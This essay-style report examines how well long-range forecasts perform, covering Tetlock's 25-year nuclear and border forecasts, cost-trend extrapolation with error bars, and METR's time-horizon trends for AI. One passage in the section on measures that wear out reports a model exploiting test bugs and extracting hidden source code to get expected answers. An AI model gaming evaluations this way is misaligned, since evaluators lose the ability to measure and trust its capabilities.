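In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the accuracy of experts in Tetlock's earlier project "declined toward chance five years out". That project, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, collected thousands of probabilities from experts on politics and economics. But accuracy can decline towards chance without reaching it, and Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than he had expected. For forecasts of one or two years, the experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points and accounted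 for about 16% of the variation in outcomes. For forecasts of mostly three to five years, the figures were about 16 points and 13%, so the experts were unimpressive over both periods.

The 2005 book had almost no evidence about longer horizons because only a few ten-year forecasts, and no 25-year ones, had come due by then. Tetlock and colleagues now say the project had no data showing that forecasts beyond three or five years are futile.

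### Probabilities for 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked a few of his experts to forecast much further ahead, and in 2022 he could score their answers. He questioned 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each gave the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, after at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, including secessions. Tetlock and colleagues chose questions about slow-changing things to give the forecasters a fair chance.

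Both groups included specialists. Four of the 13 people in one group and 11 of the 34 in the other had worked on nuclear weapons or their spread, and nine of the 34 had written about border disputes or secession. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" rows show the score someone would get if they knew in advance how often such events would happen and gave that frequency as the probability for every country.

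| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New nuclear powers** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Border changes** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Over all three horizons, the nuclear specialists averaged 0.034 and the non-specialists 0.057. On borders, the specialists did slightly worse, at 0.097 against 0.092, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Errors about borders also grew about 2.5 times as fast as errors on the nuclear questions as the horizon lengthened.

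Nobody in 1997 could have known the base rates, so beating them after 25 years is an achievement, though the margin on borders had become small. The nuclear specialists did well mainly because they distinguished better between countries. Over 25 years, they gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three that went nuclear, an average chance of 71% to 75%, while non-specialists gave them little more than 50%. Both groups also thought Iran was about as likely as not to declare a weapon, and by 2022 it hadn't.

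*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to critics by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, measured this skill separately. Suppose one picks at random a forecast about a country that went nuclear and another about a country that didn't. Random guessing would have a 50% chance of putting the two in the right order. The specialists' forecasts had a 98% chance at five years and a 97% chance at 25 years. For non-specialists, the chance fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, it fell from 86% to 75%.

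### How much weight can the study bear?

For five of the 42 nuclear questions, the event happened within 25 years, a base rate of 12%. But Pakistan and North Korea each count twice, because Tetlock asked about them in both 1988 and 1997. The specialists' success therefore depends on three countries, two of them neighbours that tested weapons in the same month. Borders changed in nine of 40 cases, a base rate of 23%, and several of those changes were in the former Yugoslavia or around Ethiopia.

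Some of the study's statistics make this evidence look more extensive than it is. The test that found a clear advantage for nuclear specialists treated 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate cases, including six for Pakistan. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that an official who acted whenever a specialist's five-year probability reached 30% would have caught 82% of the new nuclear powers. But Pakistan was the only country on either list that tested a weapon within five years of the forecasts, so the 82% seems to mean that nine of the 11 specialists in 1997 gave Pakistan at least 30%.

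Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and Tetlock told them to round any chance below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. The rounding hardly affects a Brier score, but it hides the distinctions that matter most for a catastrophe. A forecaster who thought a disaster had a 4% chance and one who thought it had a one-in-a-million chance would both have written "0".

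Tetlock and colleagues also tested whether the specialists had been lucky in how history went, by rescoring the forecasts as if events had turned out differently. If Iran had become a nuclear power after 2008, the specialists' lead would have grown slightly. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then followed Iran, everyone's scores would have been much worse and the lead would have shrunk, but the specialists would still have been ahead. The later reply claims that a chain reaction in the region would quickly have wiped out their lead. The published rescoring doesn't show that, though rescoring with a longer chain might.

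Nuclear war is a more worrying case. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had used one, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. When nothing happens, the lowest forecast scores best, whether or not there was good reason for it. The specialists' better record also doesn't help with the forecast over 100 years, because the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%.

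The study is good evidence that some political outcomes can be forecast 25 years ahead. It is much weaker evidence that specialists forecast them better than other people, since they had an advantage on only one of the two subjects. Tetlock and colleagues say that their samples were small, that their questions were easy and came from a calm period of history, and that they were surprised to find anything worth publishing.

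### What carries over to technology

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that the nuclear specialists had an advantage because they know what a country needs to get a bomb and can check whether each country has it. A country needs certain materials, engineers and money, as well as a government that thinks the bomb is worth the sanctions. Borders change for many more reasons, most of them local, so a person who understands Quebec may know nothing useful about Eritrea. Expertise should help most where causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them.

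In the late 1970s, the California Energy Commission had to forecast how fast demand for electricity would grow. Air conditioners had driven much of the earlier growth, but nearly every home in the Sacramento valley already had one. The commission reasoned that demand would therefore grow more slowly, and it was right. It could still have been wrong if people had moved into much larger houses or kept them much colder.

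Forecasts about computing have also done well. In a 1967 book, Herman Kahn, a founder of scenario planning, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright judged in 2002 that fewer than half had arrived in time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. He attributed this higher rate to the long, steady improvement of the underlying parts, such as computer chips. Mullins applied her own rule to 32 forecasts from the same book and counted 12 successes.

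In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, two US Army researchers, checked forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Accuracy was fairly high overall, and higher for technologies that gather or process information than for those meant to have physical effects. Muehlhauser lists their study and Albright's among those with many of the weaknesses he describes, so the exact percentages deserve little trust, but both studies found that forecasters did better on information technology. This is mildly encouraging for anyone forecasting how cheap computing will become, but less helpful for forecasting what people will do with it, because a list of expected inventions rarely covers that.

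Dates are harder to forecast. In Mullins's sample, the trend forecasts that eventually came true were off by an average of 5.4 years, and the expert panels' were off by ten years. These averages understate the error because they exclude forecasts that never came true, which were most of the panels' forecasts. An error of five to ten years may not matter to someone planning a power grid, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to delay AI by a year or two.

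The evidence on social consequences is more indirect, but it points the same way. Forecasts about the economy had the lowest success rate in Mullins's sample. The energy forecasters misjudged how millions of people and companies would respond to higher prices, which depended on inventions and laws that did not yet exist. Craig and colleagues point out that a warning can also fail because people believe it and act to prevent what it describes. Some of the energy studies did influence policy. A forecast of disaster from AI would also be hard to score if it persuaded governments to prevent one.

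The 25-year study also did not test whether specialists could predict when a new capability would arrive or how dangerous it would be, which are the questions that matter most for AI. Nuclear weapons had existed for more than forty years when Tetlock asked his first question, and the specialists had to judge only who would get them next. The closest equivalent for AI is forecasting which countries will be able to build a model as good as today's best, given their chips, engineers and motives. A specialist might do well at that. Nothing in these records shows that anyone can answer the other two questions 25 years ahead for a capability that has never existed.

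## Extrapolating measured trends, with error bars

The official forecast of American energy use that turned out 95% too high had extended a steady trend without giving probabilities, so readers could not tell how far energy use might depart from the trend. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out a margin of error for trends in technology costs and tested it on past data. They wanted to answer a sceptic who asks why solar panels, whose price had fallen about 10% a year since 1980, shouldn't become expensive again.

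### Progress as a random walk

Many technologies get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year. This is a general form of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A constant percentage fall becomes a straight line if one plots the logarithm of the cost, so Farmer and Lafond work with logarithms. If y is the log of the cost in year t, they assume that

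y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The effects of shocks are permanent in this model. If a silicon shortage makes panels 10% more expensive this year, the forecaster expects the price to fall at its average rate from that higher level.

To make a forecast, she averages the last m yearly changes and assumes that this average will continue for τ more years. New shocks will push the cost off course. Each adds σ² to the variance of her error, and the variances of independent shocks add up, so over τ years they contribute σ²τ. Her estimate of the trend will also be slightly wrong. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of σ²/m, and she repeats the same mistake every year, so after τ years the mistake is τ times as large and its variance τ² times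 as large. Adding the two gives

error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Good and bad shocks partly cancel out, but an error in the trend accumulates. The two sources of error are equally large when the forecast horizon, τ, equals the length of the data record, m. If a forecast reaches further ahead than the data go back, a wrong trend is therefore a bigger concern than future shocks.

Suppose σ is 0.15, about the figure for solar panels, and she has 20 yearly changes. At ten years the variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 5) = 0.34, so the standard deviation is 0.58. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, or 1.14 in logs, which is a factor of about 3. The true cost should then lie between about a third of her forecast and three times it.

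| Forecast horizon | 95% range, simple formula | 95% range, with both corrections below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | factor of 2 either way | factor of 3 |
| 10 years | factor of 3 | factor of 5 |
| 30 years | factor of 13 | factor of 40 |

Most of the difference between the columns comes from autocorrelation. In the data, a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so shocks cancel out less than the simple formula assumes. Farmer and Lafond got the best match by letting 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. The smaller correction allows for error in σ, which the forecaster has to estimate from the same short record. That record may cover an unusually calm period, so she widens her range a little, using 2.09 standard deviations instead of 1.96 when she has 20 yearly changes.

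A forecast that is uncertain by a factor of 40 can still be useful for some questions. If the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by 0.10 a year on trend, the corrected formula gives about an 11% chance that the technology will cost more in ten years than it does today, and a 5% chance that it will in 30 years. The price in 30 years is much harder to predict, but a forecaster can be more confident that it will have fallen.

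### How the method did on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly become cheaper, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. Cost declines among the other 53 ranged from about 2% a year for milk to about 40% a year for transistors. They tested the method on these past records, estimating each trend from only five yearly changes and forecasting costs up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this from every possible starting year produced 6,391 forecasts.

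The simple formula understated the average squared error by about half. With autocorrelation included, the predicted errors closely matched the real ones at nearly every horizon from one to 20 years. The 63% figure was chosen to produce a good match, so the fit is partly built in. But choosing a single number did not guarantee a match across horizons or in the shape of the error distribution, and the formula matched both. Beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

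A forecast for solar panels, based on 33 yearly price changes, gave about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level.

The test is less general than the number of forecasts suggests, because 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals, plastics or metals. It also doesn't check the 30-year figures in the table, which assume that errors keep growing in the same way after year 20. And the researchers used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. This matters because the vast majority of technologies haven't become cheaper after inflation, according to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022). The method gives good evidence about how long an established improvement will last, but it can't identify which new technology will start to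 improve.

### Experience curves

Moore's law treats costs as falling with time. Under the older Wright's law, published in 1936 and also called the experience curve, cost instead falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If the fall is 20% per doubling, ten doublings cut the cost to about 11% of where it started.

Nagy and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found Wright's law and Moore's law about equally accurate. Past data can barely distinguish them, because they give the same forecast when production grows exponentially, and production of most improving technologies has grown steadily for decades. The choice between them still matters for policy, because under Wright's law a government can expect cheaper solar panels sooner if it buys more now, while under Moore's law the price falls at the same rate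 however many it buys.

Moore's law and Wright's law also give different forecasts when growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's law.

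Their result for wind is more troubling for anyone who extends a single trend line. The cost of turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades. A forecaster who extends the trend in the total cost will predict that wind power keeps getting cheaper, but if she extends each part separately, she will predict that the cost flattens out towards $35 per megawatt-hour, because the part that isn't improving makes up more and more of the total. In 2022 Way and colleagues, who included Farmer, assumed no lower limit on costs, because solar had repeatedly fallen below the limits that other modellers had set. That was a good reason to distrust guessed limits, but the limit for wind comes from the data. A forecaster can't use the error formula to decide whether to extend the total or its parts.

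### Models against experts

Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared model forecasts based on these rules with estimates and ranges given by specialists, a method called expert elicitation. For six energy technologies with existing expert forecasts, they calculated what the models would have predicted in the same past years, then checked both sets of forecasts against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and their middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies.

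The experts' main fault was overconfidence, as their ranges were usually too narrow. But both groups of forecasts underestimated how fast costs would fall for five of the six technologies. A model that extends past trends could not account for how strongly governments would support renewable energy in those years. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one of the researchers' institutes, adds that no forecast extended more than ten years ahead and that the researchers don't claim models always beat experts. Because the six technologies come from one industry and were affected by the same policies, they are closer to two or three independent cases than to six. Still, the finding agrees with results from other subjects, where simple extrapolation has beaten many individual forecasters.

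Experts may be more useful when a technology has no record to extend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method, developed by Sievert and colleagues in 2024, in which experts rate only how complex a design is and how much each installation must be customised. Researchers then apply a rate of improvement from older technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost range overlapped with actual costs. The researchers already knew how these three had turned out, so success on a technology still in development would be more convincing.

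### A fifty-year decision

Way and colleagues provide the best case for probabilistic forecasting over decades. They used these methods to ask whether replacing fossil fuels quickly would cost more than keeping them. Governments had been relying on large economic models of the energy system, which had a poor record on solar power. Nine modelling teams had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year.

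They compared a fast transition, which nearly eliminates fossil fuels by around 2050, with a future in which fossil fuels remain dominant. For each, they used Wright's law with error bars to simulate many possible cost paths for solar, wind, batteries and the equipment that makes hydrogen. They used a different model for coal, oil and gas, whose prices have gone up and down for 140 years with no lasting trend. Then they added up the cost of the whole energy system to 2070.

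The fast transition was cheaper in about 80% of the simulations. Its expected saving was roughly $12 trillion with future costs discounted at 1.4% a year, and $5 trillion at 5%, not counting any benefit to the climate. The simulations could be used to judge which choice was probably better even though the uncertainty about any one technology stayed large, with a 95% range for the cost of solar power in 2050 of about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

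The 80% accounts for uncertainty about costs but assumes that the world could build everything on schedule. It estimates how the result changes with what governments choose, not whether the transition will happen. The estimated saving could be wrong if building more panels doesn't make them cheaper, so Way and colleagues repeated the analysis with Moore's law, under which costs fall over time regardless of how many are built. The fast transition was still cheaper.

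The method works here because forecasters can learn from dozens of other technologies how often trends change. They also have decades of data, and a kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same product in 2026 as in 1976. Even in cost data, the product doesn't always stay the same, since a modern television is much better than an old one. The decision was also unusually simple to evaluate. Both futures had to supply the same heat, light and transport, so the researchers could compare costs without deciding how much those services were worth.

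### Which trend for AI?

AI researchers have had one famous success with this approach. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the line correctly pointed to a program overtaking the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Russell and Norvig had thirty years of data and a rating scale that meant the same thing throughout, but no such scale exists for general intelligence.

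The nearest substitute comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It gives them tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have done, and measures each task's difficulty by how long those people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% time horizon of a little over five hours.

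The horizon has grown exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on the start date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole series since 2019 and 89 days for models released since 2024. The rate also depends on the tasks used. According to the LessWrong post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, revising the set of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose by only about half an hour.

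| Data used | Doubling time | Implied growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 21-fold |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 48-fold |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 290-fold |

Two years on from Claude Opus 4.5, the slowest trend reaches tasks that take a person just under two working weeks. The fastest reaches tasks that take about nine months of full-time work, 22 times as long. In the solar-like example, under the simple formula, the top of the 95% range is 22 times the bottom only after about 15 years.

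Farmer and Lafond found that cost forecasts improved as they used more historical data, which would favour the 196-day trend. But that trend soon looked too slow. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that it implied a best time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She had considered the trend when making her own forecasts for the year, and within a month they felt much too conservative to her. By May, METR had estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

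But the faster trend is based on about two years of data. If AI progress behaved like the cost of a technology, then in any forecast more than two years ahead, error in the estimated trend would contribute more to the forecast error than all future shocks combined. Farmer and Lafond also found that fast-improving technologies have larger shocks, and few technologies have improved this fast.

The speed-up may also have a temporary cause. Another LessWrong post, *METR time horizons*, links it to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Companies could increase spending on this very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it is a large part, that spending can grow only about as fast as the budgets themselves, so the author expects slower progress from 2026 or 2027. This explanation is plausible, but the measurements so far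 can't confirm it or rule it out.

### Measures that wear out

METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because it had too few tasks that long. Models had also begun to cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had assessed in the same way, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR could not give a robust figure for the model's horizon, because the result depended heavily on how the testers treated such runs. In September METR (2026) used just five tasks to assess the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5.

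A newer update from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress is still exponential on some tasks that a computer can mark, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. An average over both kinds of task would depend on how many of each the testers included.

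Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, stop being useful even faster. Sarma and colleagues report that leading ones often become saturated within two years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for further progress to show. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, the best score was below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% with software that OpenAI helped design and 62.7% with the organisers' neutral version, as Live Science reports in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. That gap, for one model in one month, is larger than many forecasters would expect from a year of progress. Researchers respond with harder tests, such as *GDPx* by Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), on which the best model scores 12%, but forecasters then have to start again with a single data point.

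The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, so that new tests can extend the series as models reach the top scores on old ones. The index has been steadier than the time horizons, which makes it better for judging whether progress is speeding up. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that it had grown by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. The index is harder to use for other purposes, because a point doesn't correspond to an amount of work, money or danger.

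Even this steadiness may depend on which models one counts. In November a METR study of Anthropic, which drew on the company's internal information, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Discussing the study in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. A forecaster who expects that to continue must assume how strong the feedback will be, in addition to extending the trend.

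### Why a capability trend is not a trend in benefit or harm

Even if METR's series were perfectly regular, a minister would still need to convert hours of task length into cures found or people harmed, and nobody knows that conversion. The conversion for electricity is simple, because halving the cost of a megawatt-hour halves that part of the bill.

Part of the difficulty is reliability. A model that completes a task half the time is useful to a programmer who can check the result and try again, but dangerous in a job where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Real work is also messier than a test. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on tasks its own researchers gave to AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the trend implied. Four months at one company is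 a short record, and Naam is arguing for a conclusion, but the data deserve weight because they come from actual use.

Harm may not grow smoothly even if capability does. If a serious cyberattack takes two weeks of skilled work, models that can do only two days of it may cause little damage, and the danger could rise sharply once they can do all of it. The same ability would help defenders find and repair weaknesses. Whether the public ended up safer would depend on who got the model first and how quickly they used it, neither of which appears in METR's data.

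A fast trend can still be useful for estimating dates. Suppose experts' estimates of the horizon an attacker needs differ by a factor of ten. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, their dates for the danger are only about ten months apart, and if it doubles every 196 days, they are 21 months apart. A government could reasonably use the earlier date as a deadline for testing its defences without first settling how much damage an attack would do.

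The value of delay is much harder to estimate. Pausing AI progress for a year would forgo a 17-fold increase in the time horizon on the faster trend and less than a fourfold increase on the slower one. Amodei's argument depends on how much safer researchers could make the models in that year, while critics of delay care about the cures and income lost. There is no measured trend to extrapolate for either.

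## Base rates from steam, electricity and computing

When a technology has no trend worth extrapolating, forecasters can look at how long similar technologies took to change the economy and how much harm they did in the process. For AI, they usually look at steam, electricity and computing, the three general-purpose technologies whose economic effects researchers have studied most closely.

### How many cases are there?

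In *Economic Transformations* (2005), the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list 24 general-purpose technologies from roughly the last 11,000 years. The list starts with the domestication of plants and ends with nanotechnology, which they expected to qualify during this century. Over the whole period, one arrived about every 450 years. But seven, including the car, the computer and the internet, date from the twentieth century, or one about every 14 years. A base rate taken from the twentieth century is therefore about 30 times higher than one taken from the whole period.

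Historians also disagree about which technologies belong on the list. Mokyr (2006), reviewing *Economic Transformations*, wonders why ships qualify when the screw, which is useful in almost any machine, does not. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2017), in *General purpose technologies in theory, application and controversy*, accept that some cases will always be doubtful. They look for technologies that start out crude, have no close substitute and make many further inventions possible. They note that some economists recognise only two or three since the Industrial Revolution.

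A list of transformative technologies such as steam, electricity and computing includes only those that succeeded. Hydrogen fuel cells had much of the same potential, according to Bekar and colleagues, but never became efficient enough to spread. So the list can't show how often a promising technology transforms an economy.

Steam, electricity and computing all took decades to raise productivity noticeably, but three cases are a small sample. Even if only half of all general-purpose technologies were slow, three picked at random would all be slow one time in eight. The three cases are also not independent, since computers run on electricity and many power stations run on steam.

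### Decades before the gains

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam added to the growth of output per worker in Britain.

| Period | Steam's contribution, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam made its largest contribution about a century later. Early engines burned a lot of coal, and water wheels were often cheaper. Railways supplied well over half of the gain from steam between 1850 and 1870, so someone studying pumps and factory engines in 1800 would have missed the most important use.

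Electricity was somewhat quicker. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and reached about half only around 1920. Productivity growth in manufacturing jumped during the 1920s, and David linked about half of the jump to the spread of electric motors.

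Much of the delay in electrifying factories came from the buildings. A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, so owners crowded the machines around the shafts on several floors. Swapping the engine for one large motor saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, on a single floor. That usually required a new building, and an owner whose old factory still made money had good reason to wait.

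Computing followed a similar path. Intel sold the first microprocessor in 1971, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995, then by about 3% a year for a decade. Growth then slowed again.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, find that firms that first hired staff in 1978 or later held 42% of American payroll jobs by 1998, while employment at older firms fell. They can't say how much of this shift computers caused, because new firms replace old ones in any period. But if a technology spreads partly through companies that do not yet exist, surveys of existing companies will be a poor guide to its future.

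Part of the delay may come from how statisticians measure productivity, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a company with 100 staff moves ten of them from serving customers to redesigning its work around new software. Statisticians see 100 people producing about 10% less, because they don't count most of the redesign as output. A few years later the same 100 people produce 20% more than at the start. Statisticians credit the whole gain to higher productivity, because they never counted the redesign as an investment. Measured productivity therefore dips below its true level and later rises faster than true productivity, roughly in the shape of a J. After correcting for such investments related to computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American productivity was 15.9% above the official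 level in 2017.

The J-curve can also be used to excuse failure, because a company whose AI project is failing will show the same early dip. Weak productivity figures are therefore not evidence of a coming boom. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) more cautiously treats AI spending and use as preconditions for growth, not proof of it. A general-purpose technology also doesn't have to cause a dip. Bekar and colleagues point out that only the early theories made a slowdown inevitable, because their builders designed them to produce one.

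Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with shorter delays for newer ones. This is the delay before a technology arrives in a country, and for a chatbot it is close to zero wherever people have phones and the company allows access. The dispute about AI is mostly over the later delay that David described, while people reorganise their work.

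### Will AI take decades as well?

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. In slides on the same work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. The essay divides progress into invention, innovation and diffusion, and faster invention does not necessarily speed up the other two. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model (invention), a legal research tool that uses it (innovation) and many law firms adopting the tool (diffusion).

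According to the essay, diffusion is likely to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of its examples is a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in a hospital. After such a failure, a hospital has good reason to test the next tool for longer, no matter how capable its model is.

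The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reaches a similar conclusion about timing in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries have gained a lasting economic lead more by spreading general-purpose technologies through many industries over several decades than by inventing them first. In his account, the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century partly because it trained more ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to use.

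Critics doubt that the comparison holds. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. An electric motor could not help its owner redesign the factory, but an AI system can already write some of the software that connects it to a company's records, and a more capable one might plan the company's reorganisation and train its staff. It might also speed up the research that produces its successors.

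These replies show that AI could shorten the delay, but not by how much. AI can't do much about a hospital's liability for mistakes or a company's contract with its current supplier. In many industries, more intelligence may barely shorten the slowest steps.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Esposito and Zhang, who work for the AI company micro1, compare how fast American workers took up three technologies. They count years from what they take to be each technology's first usable product: the first mass-market personal computers in 1977, the commercial internet, which opened in 1995, and OpenAI's GPT-2 model in 2019.

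| Technology | Years since first usable product | Workers using it for their job |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1984 | 7 | 25% |
| Computers, 1993 | 16 | 46% |
| Internet, 2001 | 6 | 42% |
| Generative AI, 2026 | 7 | 45% |

Counting from GPT-2, AI has spread much faster than computers and about as fast as the internet. But few people outside research ever used GPT-2. If we count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI reached 45% adoption in about three and a half years, well ahead of both computers and the internet. Anthropic (2025), which sells AI, calls the speed of adoption unprecedented, which is fair only if we count from ChatGPT.

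AI also had an advantage over electricity, because it runs on devices people already own. Anthropic notes that electricity took more than 30 years to get from cities to farm households, which had to wait for power lines. According to *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), 80% of students at one elite American college used AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. Students are an easy case, because they can change how they work without asking others to change theirs.

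Businesses have moved more slowly. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7% of companies with employees used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10% did in October 2025. The next month it began asking about AI use in any part of the business, and the figure jumped to 17%, mostly because of the new question. By October 2026 it had reached 24%. At that pace it would pass half around 2030, but the survey counts a company that uses AI once a fortnight to write an advert the same as one that has reorganised around AI.

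A technology can be widely used and still have little visible effect on national productivity figures. In one large study, customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour. If the 45% of workers who use AI all used it for a tenth of their hours, and it made those hours 25% more productive, output per hour would rise by only about 1.1%. Spread over three years, that rise would be hard to see, because productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next.

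The evidence on AI and jobs is mixed. A study of Danish workers ruled out effects larger than 2% on pay or hours two years after adoption. A US study found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to others. Esposito and Zhang also cite two studies that found 10% to 20% more new companies in industries where AI is most useful to founders, though payroll figures don't yet show extra jobs from those companies.

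Esposito and Zhang built a model to see what could be learned from payroll statistics. In it, a sudden 50% improvement in AI's efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6%. If the same improvement is spread over seven years, hours fall by at most about 0.2% and recover by about the seventh year. Through March 2026, American payrolls showed no fall like the one in the sudden case. But Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that the gradual case looks almost the same as no effect at all.

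Small measured effects therefore fit both views. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to stay small for years. People who expect AI to speed its own progress also expect little effect on national figures until AI can do whole jobs, since a process that doubles every year looks flat while it is still small. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise any assumption of slow progress if AI completes several-week software projects by itself or automates more than half of AI research. These are good warning signs about capability, but Narayanan and Kapoor could accept both and still expect hospitals to take decades to adopt AI. The share of working hours spent using AI, and how quickly companies adopt each new model for serious work, would be better evidence about diffusion.

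### Two readings of the same history

People who expect AI to break with the past often cite a much longer record of economic growth. Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by about 0.15% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.3% a year from then until 1820 and 0.9% a year over the next half-century. Since 1950 it has grown by more than 3% a year. The time output takes to double has fallen from over four centuries to less than 25 years. They argue that growth has sped up before and that AI could speed it up again.

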